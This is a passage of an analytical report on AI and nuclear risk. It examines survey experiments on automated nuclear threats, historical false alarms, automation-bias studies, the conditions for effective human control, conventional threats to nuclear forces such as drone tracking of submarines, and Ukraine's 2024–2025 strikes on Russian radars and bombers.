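Schwartz and Horowitz ran three preregistered survey experiments in Britain to test whether people find automated nuclear threats more convincing. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin first warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. Respondents then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO does so. In one version Putin decides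 whether to launch, while in the other artificial intelligence launches automatically when Russian sensors detect the NATO missiles or aircraft, and Western intelligence confirms that the system is on.

The first study, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, about 400 for each explicit threat. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060. It dropped a sentence stating that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, which made any difference between the variants harder to detect. The third, in October 2024, had 117 Members of Parliament, who read both variants in random order.

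Making the threat explicit had a clear effect in all three studies. In the first, 35 per cent of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line after the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. The effect of automation itself was less consistent:

| Automated compared with human-controlled threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
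|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | About 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (0.6 points) |
| Opposition to crossing the line | Higher; 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | Higher, but not significantly | Higher, by 0.18 on a 7-point scale |
| Perceived chance of accidental use | About 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (1.6 points) |

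The theory predicts that people give in to automated threats because they find them more believable. The MPs did not find the automated threat more believable, putting the chance of nuclear use at roughly 39 per cent in both variants, yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when facing it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or expected voters to forgive them more readily for backing down against a machine. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results. The finding needs replication because the study had 117 respondents and the effect was 0.18 points.

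The public's answers do not fully fit the theory either. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents could help a threat succeed, but they measured that fear by asking about the chance of nuclear use even if NATO *respects* the line, which is *q* in the model above. In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about the same amount whether or not NATO crossed the line. Yielding would therefore have reduced the perceived risk by about as much as it did under the human-controlled threat, yet more respondents wanted to yield. They may have been reacting to a frightening idea rather than comparing risks, though some may have assumed that yielding would end the crisis and get the machine switched off.

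Threats also had drawbacks for Russia. Compared with the vague warning, explicit threats of either kind in the public studies made Russia seem more dangerous, raised support for a significant increase in military spending and lowered support for nuclear disarmament. A leader who won the crisis could therefore face a better-armed opponent some years later. In the first study, automation did not significantly add to this backlash, perhaps because alarm about Russia was already high.

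An MP answering a survey risks nothing and decides alone, whereas a government in a real crisis would argue with its allies, look for a way to disable the system and perhaps respond with its own threat. It would also have to judge whether the system was on, which intelligence agencies confirmed in the experiment. The stated probabilities are also hard to take literally. Someone who believed there was a 39 per cent chance of a nuclear attack on Europe would need a very strong reason to cross the line, yet the MPs' average answer still seems to have leaned towards crossing it.

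The system in the survey also isn't retaliatory in Perimeter's sense, because it fires a nuclear weapon in response to conventional aircraft over Estonia, while Perimeter launches only after nuclear explosions on home soil. The experiments therefore test automation as a tool for blackmail and offer little evidence on whether it helps deter a nuclear attack. To act on their results, a government would have to connect its nuclear weapons to sensors that monitor a conventional battle, which produce false or ambiguous readings far more often than sensors that detect nuclear explosions.

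## When human control over nuclear use is effective

A state would openly give up human control if it let battlefield sensors trigger nuclear launches, but it can also lose control while a person still approves every launch. Human control is effective if the person who approves the use of force has the time, information and authority to decide otherwise, and nominal if the approval is only a formality. Both put a human in the loop, so the loop terms cannot distinguish a president who weighs the evidence from one who agrees to whatever the briefers recommend.

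When a nuclear decision depends on a machine's output, effective control has four conditions:

- The person has enough time to question the machine's report before he must decide.
- He has information that did not pass through the same machine. Two screens fed by one computer count as one source.
- He understands how the machine fails, so he knows what a mistake might look like.
- He has the authority to refuse, and his refusal stops whatever the report set in motion.

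### American false alarms in 1979 and 1980

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian headquarters, analyses data from the American warning sensors and sends the results to other command posts. Its satellites also react to sources of heat other than missiles. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), counts the conferences that duty officers held in the eighteen months to June 1980. They held 3,703 routine conferences about harmless readings or changes to the sensors, and another 147, or about two a week, about detections that might threaten North America. Four times they called a threat assessment conference, which brings in officers as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They have never called the final kind of conference, which includes the president.

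On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a Soviet attack accidentally entered the live warning computers, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. Operators saw what appeared to be a full-scale attack on command centres, bombers and missile silos. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that other command posts saw it too, so it did not look like a local glitch. Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, leaders decided against retaliation six minutes later, after satellite data failed to confirm any missiles.

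The officers could hardly have found the mistake by studying the display, because the test data was designed to look like an attack. They needed, and had, sensor data that had not passed through those computers.

The next serious alarm was much less convincing. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. But NORAD, the supposed source of the warning, reported no missiles. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's command post also received a warning.

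Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were false. According to Hart and Goldwater, they concluded this because the sensors themselves had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The cause was a faulty chip, which GAO later priced at 46 cents. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending out attack warnings with zeros in place of the number of missiles, and the chip was randomly changing some of the zeros to twos. NORAD had no display of what it was transmitting. Three days later engineers looking for the fault reproduced it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

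The officers' judgment did not stop every military preparation. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the procedure for such a conference also required Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Soviet observers who noticed such preparations could not have known that a chip had caused them. Under Strategic Air Command's rules at the time, any indication of attack was enough to alert the bombers. It later required the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data first.

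President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was reportedly about to call the president about one of these alarms when he learned it was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980 and says the computers were reporting 2,200 missiles. The figure of 2,200 supports the June date, because a chip that turns zeros into twos could easily produce it.

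Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been "close to unleashing nuclear war", because trained people evaluated the data at every step. In 1985 GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." Both can be right, since starting a bomber's engines is a reaction but far short of a launch. But the senators noticed some confusion even after the crews had recognised the error, and asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray data.

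### The Soviet false alarm and the Patriot shootdowns

In September 1983, a Soviet warning computer indicated, at its highest confidence level, that five American Minuteman missiles were on their way. Sunlight reflected from clouds had registered on its satellite as rocket plumes. By Korobushin's timings, radar confirmation would come only about 16 minutes after the satellite alarm, so the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had no second source at first. He doubted the system's reliability and thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, so he reported the alarm as false.

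Petrov was right, but his reasoning from the number of missiles depended on a guess about American plans. If the fault had shown several hundred missiles, as the American test data did in 1979, the same reasoning would have led him to believe the alarm. He also could not forbid a launch and could only advise superiors who knew even less about the alarm than he did.

In the conventional case, American Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the battery's own, and the electronic system that should have identified the aircraft as friendly failed. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established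 practice of defaulting to the automated settings. According to the British inquiry into the Tornado's loss, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, lacked a full picture of the airspace, and had not trained to recognise false alarms.

| Case | Time | Independent information | Understanding of how the machine fails | Authority to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Minutes | Direct sensor data | Little help, since the display looked right | Yes |
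| June 1980 | Minutes | Direct sensor data | Some, since the numbers made no sense | Yes, but some preparations continued |
| September 1983 | Minutes | None at first | Considerable | To report a false alarm only |
| Tornado, 2003 | About one minute | Very little | Little | Yes, at a risk to the crew's own lives |

In 1979 the Americans used independent information to identify a false alarm. Petrov lacked such information in 1983, but he knew his system well enough to doubt its warning. The Patriot crew had neither advantage, and it had a stronger reason to fire, because a crew that wrongly ignores a missile homing in on its radar may die within seconds. A president with a secure second strike is under much less pressure, but a leader who doubts that his forces could retaliate after an attack is closer to the Patriot crew's position.

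### How likely an alarm is to be real

The right response to an alarm depends partly on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. As an illustration, suppose a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the periods without one. Suppose also that in quiet times an attack occurs in 1 period out of 100,000. Over 10 million such periods, the sensor detects 99 of the 100 attacks and gives about 10,000 false alarms. An alarm in quiet times therefore has roughly a 1 per cent chance of being real.

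In a severe crisis the prior chance of an attack might be 1 in 100. Out of 10,000 periods, 100 contain an attack and the sensor again detects 99, but the remaining 9,900 periods produce only about ten false alarms. About 91 per cent of alarms (99 of 109) are therefore real. In both cases the alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.99 / 0.001 = 990, but the odds before the alarm are higher in a crisis.

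The same alarm is therefore most persuasive in a crisis, and to some extent it should be. But leaders estimate the prior themselves, and frightened leaders may set it too high. If they believe the chance of attack is 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 10,000, they will conclude that an alarm is 91 per cent likely to be real when the correct figure is 9 per cent. Sensors may also produce more false alarms in a crisis because both sides' forces are moving. Even if the chance of attack really is 1 in 100, a tenfold rise in the false alarm rate, to 1 per cent, lowers the chance that an alarm is real from 91 to 50 per cent, and the rise may go unnoticed.

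A second sensor of the same quality helps a great deal if its mistakes have different causes:

| What the sensors report | Chance of attack, quiet times | Chance of attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor gives an alarm, no second sensor | 1% | 91% |
| Both give an alarm, with independent errors | 91% | 99.99% |
| Both give an alarm, but one false alarm in ten has a cause that affects both | 9% | 99% |
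| One gives an alarm, the other detects nothing | 0.01% | 9% |

The last row shows why leaders could stand down in November 1979. Even in a crisis, the chance of attack falls from 91 to 9 per cent if a second sensor detects nothing. A 9 per cent chance is still frightening, but the drop is a strong reason to wait.

The third row shows that a second sensor helps much less when both sensors can share a fault. In quiet times, if two sensors both report an attack, the chance that it is real is 91 per cent when their errors are independent, but 9 per cent when a tenth of the false alarms have a common cause. The American rule of confirming infrared data with radar would therefore give less protection if the same software interpreted both.

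### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. To study it in a military setting, Horowitz and Kahn recruited about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China and six other countries. Respondents saw ten aircraft for seven or ten seconds each and judged from the wings and tail whether each one was friendly. In most rounds an adviser then suggested an answer, and respondents could keep or change their first answer. The experimenters described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomly varied whether the advice was right.

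Respondents changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that people who know more learn when to check it.

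But the study mostly measures whether people switch their answers, and someone who switches to a correct answer is using the machine well. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, the average respondent identified only 2.65 of five aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing. People so unsure of themselves had good reason to take advice. The curve helps show who trusts AI, but it is a weak measure of how often that trust leads to mistakes.

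A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, comes closer to measuring mistakes. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where respondents could see enough to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. A statistical model restricted to wrong advice predicted rates of about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group.

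Distrust of good advice, known as algorithm aversion, seemed far more common. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures are probably much too high. They count 516 cadet trials, about the number of all easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, with an AI adviser in 44 per cent of them). The count therefore seems to include cadets who were already right and kept their answer when the AI agreed with them. The finding that cadets followed bad advice less often is sounder, because the adviser has clearly misled anyone who switches to a wrong answer.

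Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the cadets' greater accuracy in practice, which was 77 per cent against 52 per cent for the public. The public took the survey in 2022, before chatbots became widely familiar. The experiment tested only whether people follow a wrong suggestion, not whether they miss something because the machine raised no alarm, which in nuclear warning could mean missing an attack.

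A cadet looking at a picture of an aircraft is in a very different situation from a general reading a report of 2,200 missiles. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that soldiers are bound to defer to machines. An earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite is more worrying for nuclear warning. It found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A crew whose warning system has worked perfectly for ten years may therefore be poorly prepared for the system's first mistake.

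People can also make things worse by overruling a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

### AI in warning and decision support

The dispute over AI in nuclear command is mainly about deep learning, the layered neural networks behind most recent AI. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, drew on confidential talks between experts from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. All five states see value in AI for detecting threats early and supporting decisions. But some experts consider deep learning too unpredictable and opaque for any task this critical, while others think the faster analysis and more accurate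 predictions they expect from it could justify using it despite substantial risks.

Supporters have a reasonable case on detection. Software does not get tired or bored, and it can compare far more data than a crew can. It might learn to recognise sunlight on clouds. Engineers could test this ability fairly well, because the sensors record thousands of harmless events a year, and missile tests and space launches provide real rocket plumes. Shanahan lists better early warning and more consistent tracking among AI's possible stabilising effects.

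However, better analysis would probably have prevented only one of the three famous alarms. In 1983 the computer misread the satellite data, and a better program might have read them correctly. In November 1979 the data simulated a real attack, so a good program would have reported one. In June 1980 the faulty chip was in the equipment that sent out the finished analysis. NORAD's remedies were mostly simple: a program to check that outgoing messages matched the original data, a display of what NORAD was sending, and a separate building for tests.

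Faster analysis could also give a president more time. If software shortened the assessment by three minutes and the deadline stayed the same, the president would have ten minutes to decide instead of seven. But the military could also use the saved time to act sooner, as it does in conventional war. Kahn and colleagues write that in the American war against Iran, the Maven targeting system reportedly did in minutes what used to take hours or days. Before that war, twenty people in one Army unit had used Maven to match the work of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand. Cutting the staff this much also removes most of the people who might have noticed a mistake.

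The stronger objections are to software that advises a president on what to do. If it ranks the possible responses and displays only the top three, he may never learn that "wait for the radars" came fourth. He can also ask a human adviser to explain a mistaken recommendation, but Saltini says that deep-learning models can give wrong answers confidently and that their reasoning is hard or impossible to trace.

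Shanahan is most concerned about errors that spread. If one model misidentifies a vehicle and other programs use its output, a leader may receive several reports that agree only because they share a mistake. This is the shared fault in the third row of the table above, but the leader believes the second row describes his situation. An opponent could also create such agreement deliberately, for example with a faked recording of an order and matching false data.

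On balance, AI is easier to justify for sorting detections than for recommending a response. Engineers can measure how often it misclassifies a flash, but they can't test its advice the same way because there is no record of correct decisions in a nuclear war. Even for detection, at least one source of warning should not depend on the software that interprets the others, or the crew loses the independent check that worked in 1979.

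### Is a human in the loop enough?

All five states in Saltini's study support keeping humans in the loop, although it is unclear how far they mean the same thing. The argument that this is not a sufficient safeguard runs roughly as follows:

1. A human in the loop prevents a mistaken launch only if he recognises that the report of an attack is false.
2. People can do this reliably only if they have time, independent information, an understanding of how the machine fails, and authority to refuse.
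3. In a nuclear crisis, at least one of these is often missing.
4. AI in warning and decision support makes such gaps more likely.
5. A human in the loop is therefore not a sufficient safeguard.

Premise 1 is too strong. A leader can believe a false report and still decline to launch, because he wants to see whether warheads arrive or because he thinks retaliation is pointless.

Premise 2 is plausible, and the word "reliably" matters. Petrov rejected a false alarm without independent information, but few people would want to depend on the next officer doubting a warning of a larger attack.

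Premise 3 is true of a president who must decide within minutes, and it may also hold in a slower crisis if fighting has damaged the sensors. Defense Secretary Harold Brown was more optimistic in a 1980 memo quoted by Time, assuring Carter that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action based on "ambiguous computer information." His assurance did not cover information that was wrong but unambiguous, such as the display in November 1979.

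Premise 4 is the least certain. Software errors can be hard to see, and using software can mean that fewer people check for them, but software could also provide an independent check if it ran on separate data. The cadet study suggests that training may help too. The effect of AI depends on choices that governments have mostly not made public.

The conclusion holds without Premise 4, and the Patriot shootdowns support it directly, because people were present and could have held fire. But it does not imply that human control adds little. People rejected the machine's report in all three nuclear alarms, though three successes are not many. If each alarm had carried a one-in-four chance of ending in a launch, there would still have been a 42 per cent chance (0.75³) that all three ended safely.

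Governments could learn more by giving crews realistic false alarms in exercises, without telling them which alarms are false, and counting how many they reject. The exercises should run on computers kept separate from the live warning system. This would test whether crews can recognise a false report, but leaders can also misread a true one, such as a report that an opponent's drones have destroyed a warning radar.

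## Conventional autonomous weapons that threaten nuclear forces

When a conventional drone destroys a warning radar, the country that owns the radar loses part of its protection against a surprise nuclear attack. Autonomy could make such attacks cheaper and more common. Bombers and missile submarines could also be targets.

### Entanglement

Entanglement is the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces or their support systems, so that an attack on one can strike or seem to strike the other. The Atlantic Council (2021) counts Barry Posen's 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation* among the most important works on the subject. Much of the later work comes from James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. In *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), Acton argues that non-nuclear weapons can increasingly reach command and sensor systems in space or far from the fighting.

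Some of these systems serve both nuclear and conventional war. A satellite used to detect nuclear missiles also detects conventional ones, and a radio network may carry orders to both forces. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, points out that attacks on shared systems in a conventional war would also degrade the victim's nuclear command, whatever the attacker intended.

Dual-capable missiles cause a different problem, because an observer cannot see which warhead they carry. In November 2024, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Moscow notified Washington shortly beforehand, but radar tracking could not have shown that the missile carried no nuclear warhead. Acton (2020), in *Is It a Nuke?*, considers confusion before launch an underrated danger. His example in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* is the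 Chinese DF-26, which can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. If the United States destroyed launchers that it believed were conventional and some were nuclear, it would have destroyed part of China's nuclear force by mistake.

More human control over the weapon would not necessarily prevent a mistaken strike on nuclear-armed missiles. Software that recognises DF-26 launchers from photographs presumably recognises both the conventional and the nuclear-armed ones, and an officer who approves each strike sees the same images. To tell them apart, the officer would need separate intelligence about the warheads.

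Nuclear and conventional forces can also share a base, as Peczeli and Bahney (2021) note they did during the Cold War. An attack on the runway then damages both, even if the attacker is targeting only one.

The Carnegie Endowment uses "entanglement" more broadly, to include any non-nuclear threat to nuclear weapons. A drone that trails a missile submarine counts under this definition even if the submarine has no conventional role. This case is worth treating separately because the drone's owner threatens the nuclear force on purpose, while an air force that bombs a shared radar may not realise it is doing so.

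*Escalation through Entanglement* distinguishes three ways in which such attacks could lead to nuclear use. The victim may fear it is about to lose its nuclear forces, which is ordinary crisis instability. It may mistake an attack on its sensors for the start of a nuclear attack ("misinterpreted warning"). Or it may think it can still limit the damage of a nuclear war, for example with missile defences, but only until it loses the sensors that guide them. Acton calls this period the "damage-limitation window", and it gives even a state with a secure second strike a reason to act quickly.

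### The argument from vulnerability to early use

The case that autonomous conventional weapons could bring about nuclear use runs roughly as follows:

1. Autonomous systems make it cheaper to find or hit a state's nuclear forces, or to shoot down what they fire.
2. The state notices.
3. It comes to fear that it could not retaliate after a first strike.
4. It therefore disperses its weapons, lets more officers launch them, or plans to fire earlier.
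5. These changes make nuclear use more likely in a crisis.

The evidence for Premise 1 is good for targets that stand still in the open, such as parked bombers, but weaker for targets that move. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that robotics and AI could allow an attacker to track mobile missile launchers in real time, using aircraft and satellites that pass over the roads every 24 minutes. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can move 24 kilometres between passes. A single surviving missile could destroy a city, and Horowitz and colleagues object that the attacker has to follow every launcher at once, despite decoys and camouflage, with sensors that the war has not damaged.

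Premise 2 is not trivial, because a state that can track its opponent's weapons has a strong reason to hide the fact. American submarines trailed Soviet missile submarines in the Cold War, and *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet as saying that the Navy knew "exactly where they were." The Soviet Navy reportedly learned how exposed its submarines were from John Walker, an American sailor who spied for Moscow. Boulanin warned that a false belief in such a capability could have the same effect as a real one.

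The main objection to Premise 3 is that most nuclear states have more than one kind of weapon. If Russia lost its bombers, or even its submarines, it would still have hundreds of land-based warheads. The premise fits North Korea or Pakistan better than Russia or the United States, though cautious planners everywhere tend to assume that several things will go wrong at once.

States react to danger by changing the posture of their forces. Soviet leaders, for example, raised the alert level of their missile forces in the Far East for several days after border clashes with China in March 1969 (Perkovich, 2026). But Perkovich notes that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a state making such a change is preparing to launch, sending a signal or protecting its weapons. The 1969 alert therefore supports Premise 4 only in part.

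States also have safer reactions available, and this is the best objection to the argument as a whole. The possible reactions carry quite different risks:

| Reaction | What the state gains | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersal | An attacker has to find more targets | Opponents mistake it for preparation to launch |
| Delegated launch authority | Retaliation even if the leaders die | An officer fires without an order or on a wrong report |
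| Earlier launch | Missiles leave before an attack reaches them | Leaders act on a false alarm |
| Decoys, patrols, spare sensors | Weapons and warning survive | Mostly cost |

Premise 5 is doubtful for the first row, clearly true for the second and third, and probably false for the last. The Soviet Union responded to American submarines by keeping its own missile submarines in protected waters near home, which was fairly safe, but also by building Perimeter, the partly automated retaliation system, which was riskier. In 1986 the United States announced that in a war it would attack Soviet missile submarines from the start. That war never happened, so the absence of nuclear use doesn't show how Soviet leaders would have reacted to losing those submarines.

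### Tracking submarines with uncrewed vessels

The most important question is whether uncrewed vessels can find missile submarines, because American, British and French retaliation depends chiefly on these submarines. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes fail to detect each other. In 2009, the British *Vanguard* and the French *Triomphant*, both armed with nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic.

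An underwater drone has to decide whether each faint sound is a submarine or noise. Stefanick explains that a large search involves thousands or millions of these decisions an hour. Because submarines are rare and noise is common, a sensitive program overwhelms its users with false alarms, while a less sensitive one misses the submarine. Longer listening and longer arrays of microphones help, but a small drone is limited in both. More computing power cannot fully make up for a signal that is too weak.

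Searching at random for a moving target also takes longer than sweeping the area once, because the submarine can move into water that the searcher has already covered. If *T* is the time for one complete sweep, the chance that the searcher has passed within range of the submarine after time *t* is about 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*). Reaching a 95 per cent chance takes three times as long as one sweep, and reaching 99 per cent takes 4.6 times as long.

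Stefanick cites a Chinese study of a large hydrogen-powered underwater drone that could travel about 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour. On the generous assumption that it hears every submarine within five kilometres, it would sweep a strip ten kilometres wide, or 27,800 square kilometres, on one load of fuel. By this rough estimate, covering a million square kilometres once would take 36 drones, and a 95 per cent chance of finding one submarine there would take about 108. A rich navy could afford that many. But American submarines patrol in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, and searching 30 million with the same chance of success would take over 3,000 drones every twelve days, before allowing for false alarms or the journey to and from port.

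Finding a submarine once is of little use unless the drone can then follow it. At 19 kilometres an hour, the same drone would run out of fuel after 560 kilometres, or about 29 hours. Following a submarine at that speed through a 60-day patrol would take about 49 drones working in relay. A submarine that speeds up makes more noise, but its reactor lets it keep going far longer than the drone can.

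The drone also has to locate the submarine. Passive sonar, which only listens, gives the direction of a sound but not a reliable distance. A lone drone can calculate the distance only if it manoeuvres more nimbly than its target. Otherwise, several drones have to compare bearings. Active sonar gives the distance by sending out a pulse and timing the echo, but the submarine can hear the pulse from much farther away than the drone can hear the echo.

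Comparing bearings requires communication, which is perhaps the hardest part. Sound carries little data underwater, and only over fairly short distances. Longer links need a relay on the surface or in the air, which the enemy can jam or destroy. A drone could send only short reports of possible detections, but then other drones could not combine its raw data with their own weak signals. Every transmission may also reveal the drone. An autonomous drone can act without orders, but it still has to communicate to direct an armed ship hundreds of kilometres away.

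Searching for submarines from space avoids some of these problems but adds others. A laser can penetrate the upper layers of the sea but not cloud, which covers 50 to nearly 80 per cent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Radar works through cloud and might detect the disturbance a submarine leaves at the surface, but that disturbance almost disappears if the submarine stays deep and slow.

Researchers disagree about whether missile submarines can stay hidden in the long run. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020), in *Transparent Oceans?*, warn that hiding them from future sensors may become impossible. Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London, says AI, sensor networks and drones are already eroding the submarine's advantage. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* predicts drones that trail individual submarines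 or form an ocean-wide net, but says they first need better propulsion, energy storage and sonar. In the most recent detailed study, *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and only gradually. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

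Sanchez's conclusion seems right for the open ocean, because an attacker would have to solve the problems of search, pursuit and communication together, for every submarine, at nearly the same time. It is less certain for narrow waters. In testimony on China's underwater drones, Horowitz (2026) expected them to challenge the US Navy most in places like the Taiwan Strait, and thought that China could easily take the lead in fielding such systems. But American missile submarines do not need to go there. Of the nuclear states, only Britain and China have to send their missile submarines through narrow passages to reach their main targets, and China's mobile land-based missiles can reach the same targets.

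### How many submarines would survive?

Suppose a state has four submarines at sea and an attacker sinks each one it finds. If the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of finding each submarine, independently of the others, it has about a 6 per cent chance (0.5⁴) of finding all four, so the chance that at least one survives is about 94 per cent. If the chance of finding each submarine rises to 90 per cent, the chance that at least one survives falls to about 34 per cent (1 − 0.9⁴).

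Independence is a strong assumption, because all four boats may have the same noisy pump, follow the same patrol rules and receive orders over the same radio system. An attacker who discovered one such weakness could find them all. Let *p* be the chance of finding any given submarine, and let *c* be the chance that detection depends on a shared weakness, so that the attacker finds either all four or none. The chance of finding all four is then *cp* + (1 − *c*)*p*⁴.

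| Chance of finding each submarine | At least one survives: independent | One-in-five chance of a shared fate | Always a shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 98% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 85% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 34% | 30% | 10% |

Correlation matters most when each submarine is fairly safe. In the first row, a one-in-five chance that all the submarines share the same fate raises the risk of losing the whole fleet from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 50. A navy that measures only how hard each submarine is to find would miss nearly all of that risk.

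Small fleets are more vulnerable. Britain normally has one submarine on patrol, so a 50 per cent chance of finding it is a 50 per cent chance of finding all those on patrol. However, the model overstates the attacker's chances, because a submarine that has been found must still be sunk before its crew can fire. Even a single surviving submarine could do great damage. An American missile submarine carries up to 20 missiles, each with several warheads, so even in the 34 per cent case the attacker would run roughly a one-in-three risk of a devastating reply.

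### Ukraine's strikes on Russian radars and bombers

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two radars that Russia uses to detect ballistic missiles, at Armavir in the south and near Orsk, close to Kazakhstan. Satellite photographs showed damage at Armavir, but the effect at Orsk was unclear. American officials told Kyiv they were concerned. A Ukrainian official replied that Russia used the radars to follow Ukrainian drones and missiles. The Americans doubted that they had played any part in the war, but if the Ukrainian official was right, the radars were shared sensors of the kind Acton describes.

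The radar strikes needed little autonomy, because a radar station is a large building at a known location. A drone can hit it by flying to stored coordinates, without selecting a target itself.

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases in Operation Spiderweb. Trucks carried small quadcopters, hidden under the roofs of wooden cabins, close to the bases, one of which was more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The roofs were opened by remote control and the drones flew out. President Zelensky said that Ukraine used 117 drones and as many operators. The operators chose the target groups themselves and reportedly steered the drones over Russian mobile phone networks. The main achievement was smuggling the drones so close to the bases. With greater autonomy, the attack would have needed fewer operators and could have gone ahead even if Russia had shut down the phone networks.

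Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. US officials told Reuters a few days later that the drones had hit up to 20 and destroyed about ten. Russia admitted only that several aircraft had caught fire, and later said it could repair them. The figures differ partly because some include every aircraft hit and others only those destroyed, but independent counts from satellite photographs were much closer to the American figure. Losing even ten is serious, because Russia no longer builds the types most affected.

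The dual-capable bombers belong to Russia's nuclear forces, but Ukraine attacked them because Russia also used them to launch conventional cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities. Russia's published nuclear policy allows it to use nuclear weapons in response to an attack on critical sites if the attack would disrupt nuclear retaliation. The attacks in either year could have served as a pretext for nuclear use.

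Russia had several plausible reasons not to respond with nuclear weapons, though nobody outside the Kremlin knows which counted most. Its ability to launch a second strike was never in doubt. The damaged radar faced south, away from the shortest route for American land-based missiles. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to fear that a nuclear first strike would follow. The bomber raid was over within hours, so there was nothing left to pre-empt. Russia was also not losing the war, and it would probably have lost the goodwill of China and India by using nuclear weapons.

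The two cases show that an attack on nuclear forces or their warning system does not always lead to nuclear use. They are much weaker evidence about the argument from vulnerability, because Premise 3 was false in both. Testing that argument would require a case in which the attacked state feared losing its second-strike capability. In a war between the United States and China, the same drones could be the first wave of a larger attack, and the attacker would have nuclear weapons of its own.

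Russia's conduct after the attacks fits the milder parts of Premise 4. Russia reportedly moved its surviving bombers to more distant bases. In November 2024, between the radar strikes and the bomber raid, it revised its nuclear policy to cover a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across its border. That revision is not good evidence of a reaction to the radar strikes, since Moscow was then mainly trying to deter Western help for Ukraine.

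The loss of a radar can also do harm months after the attack. If a satellite gives a false alarm during an unrelated crisis, the radar is no longer available as a second source that could expose the error.

### Automated missile defence

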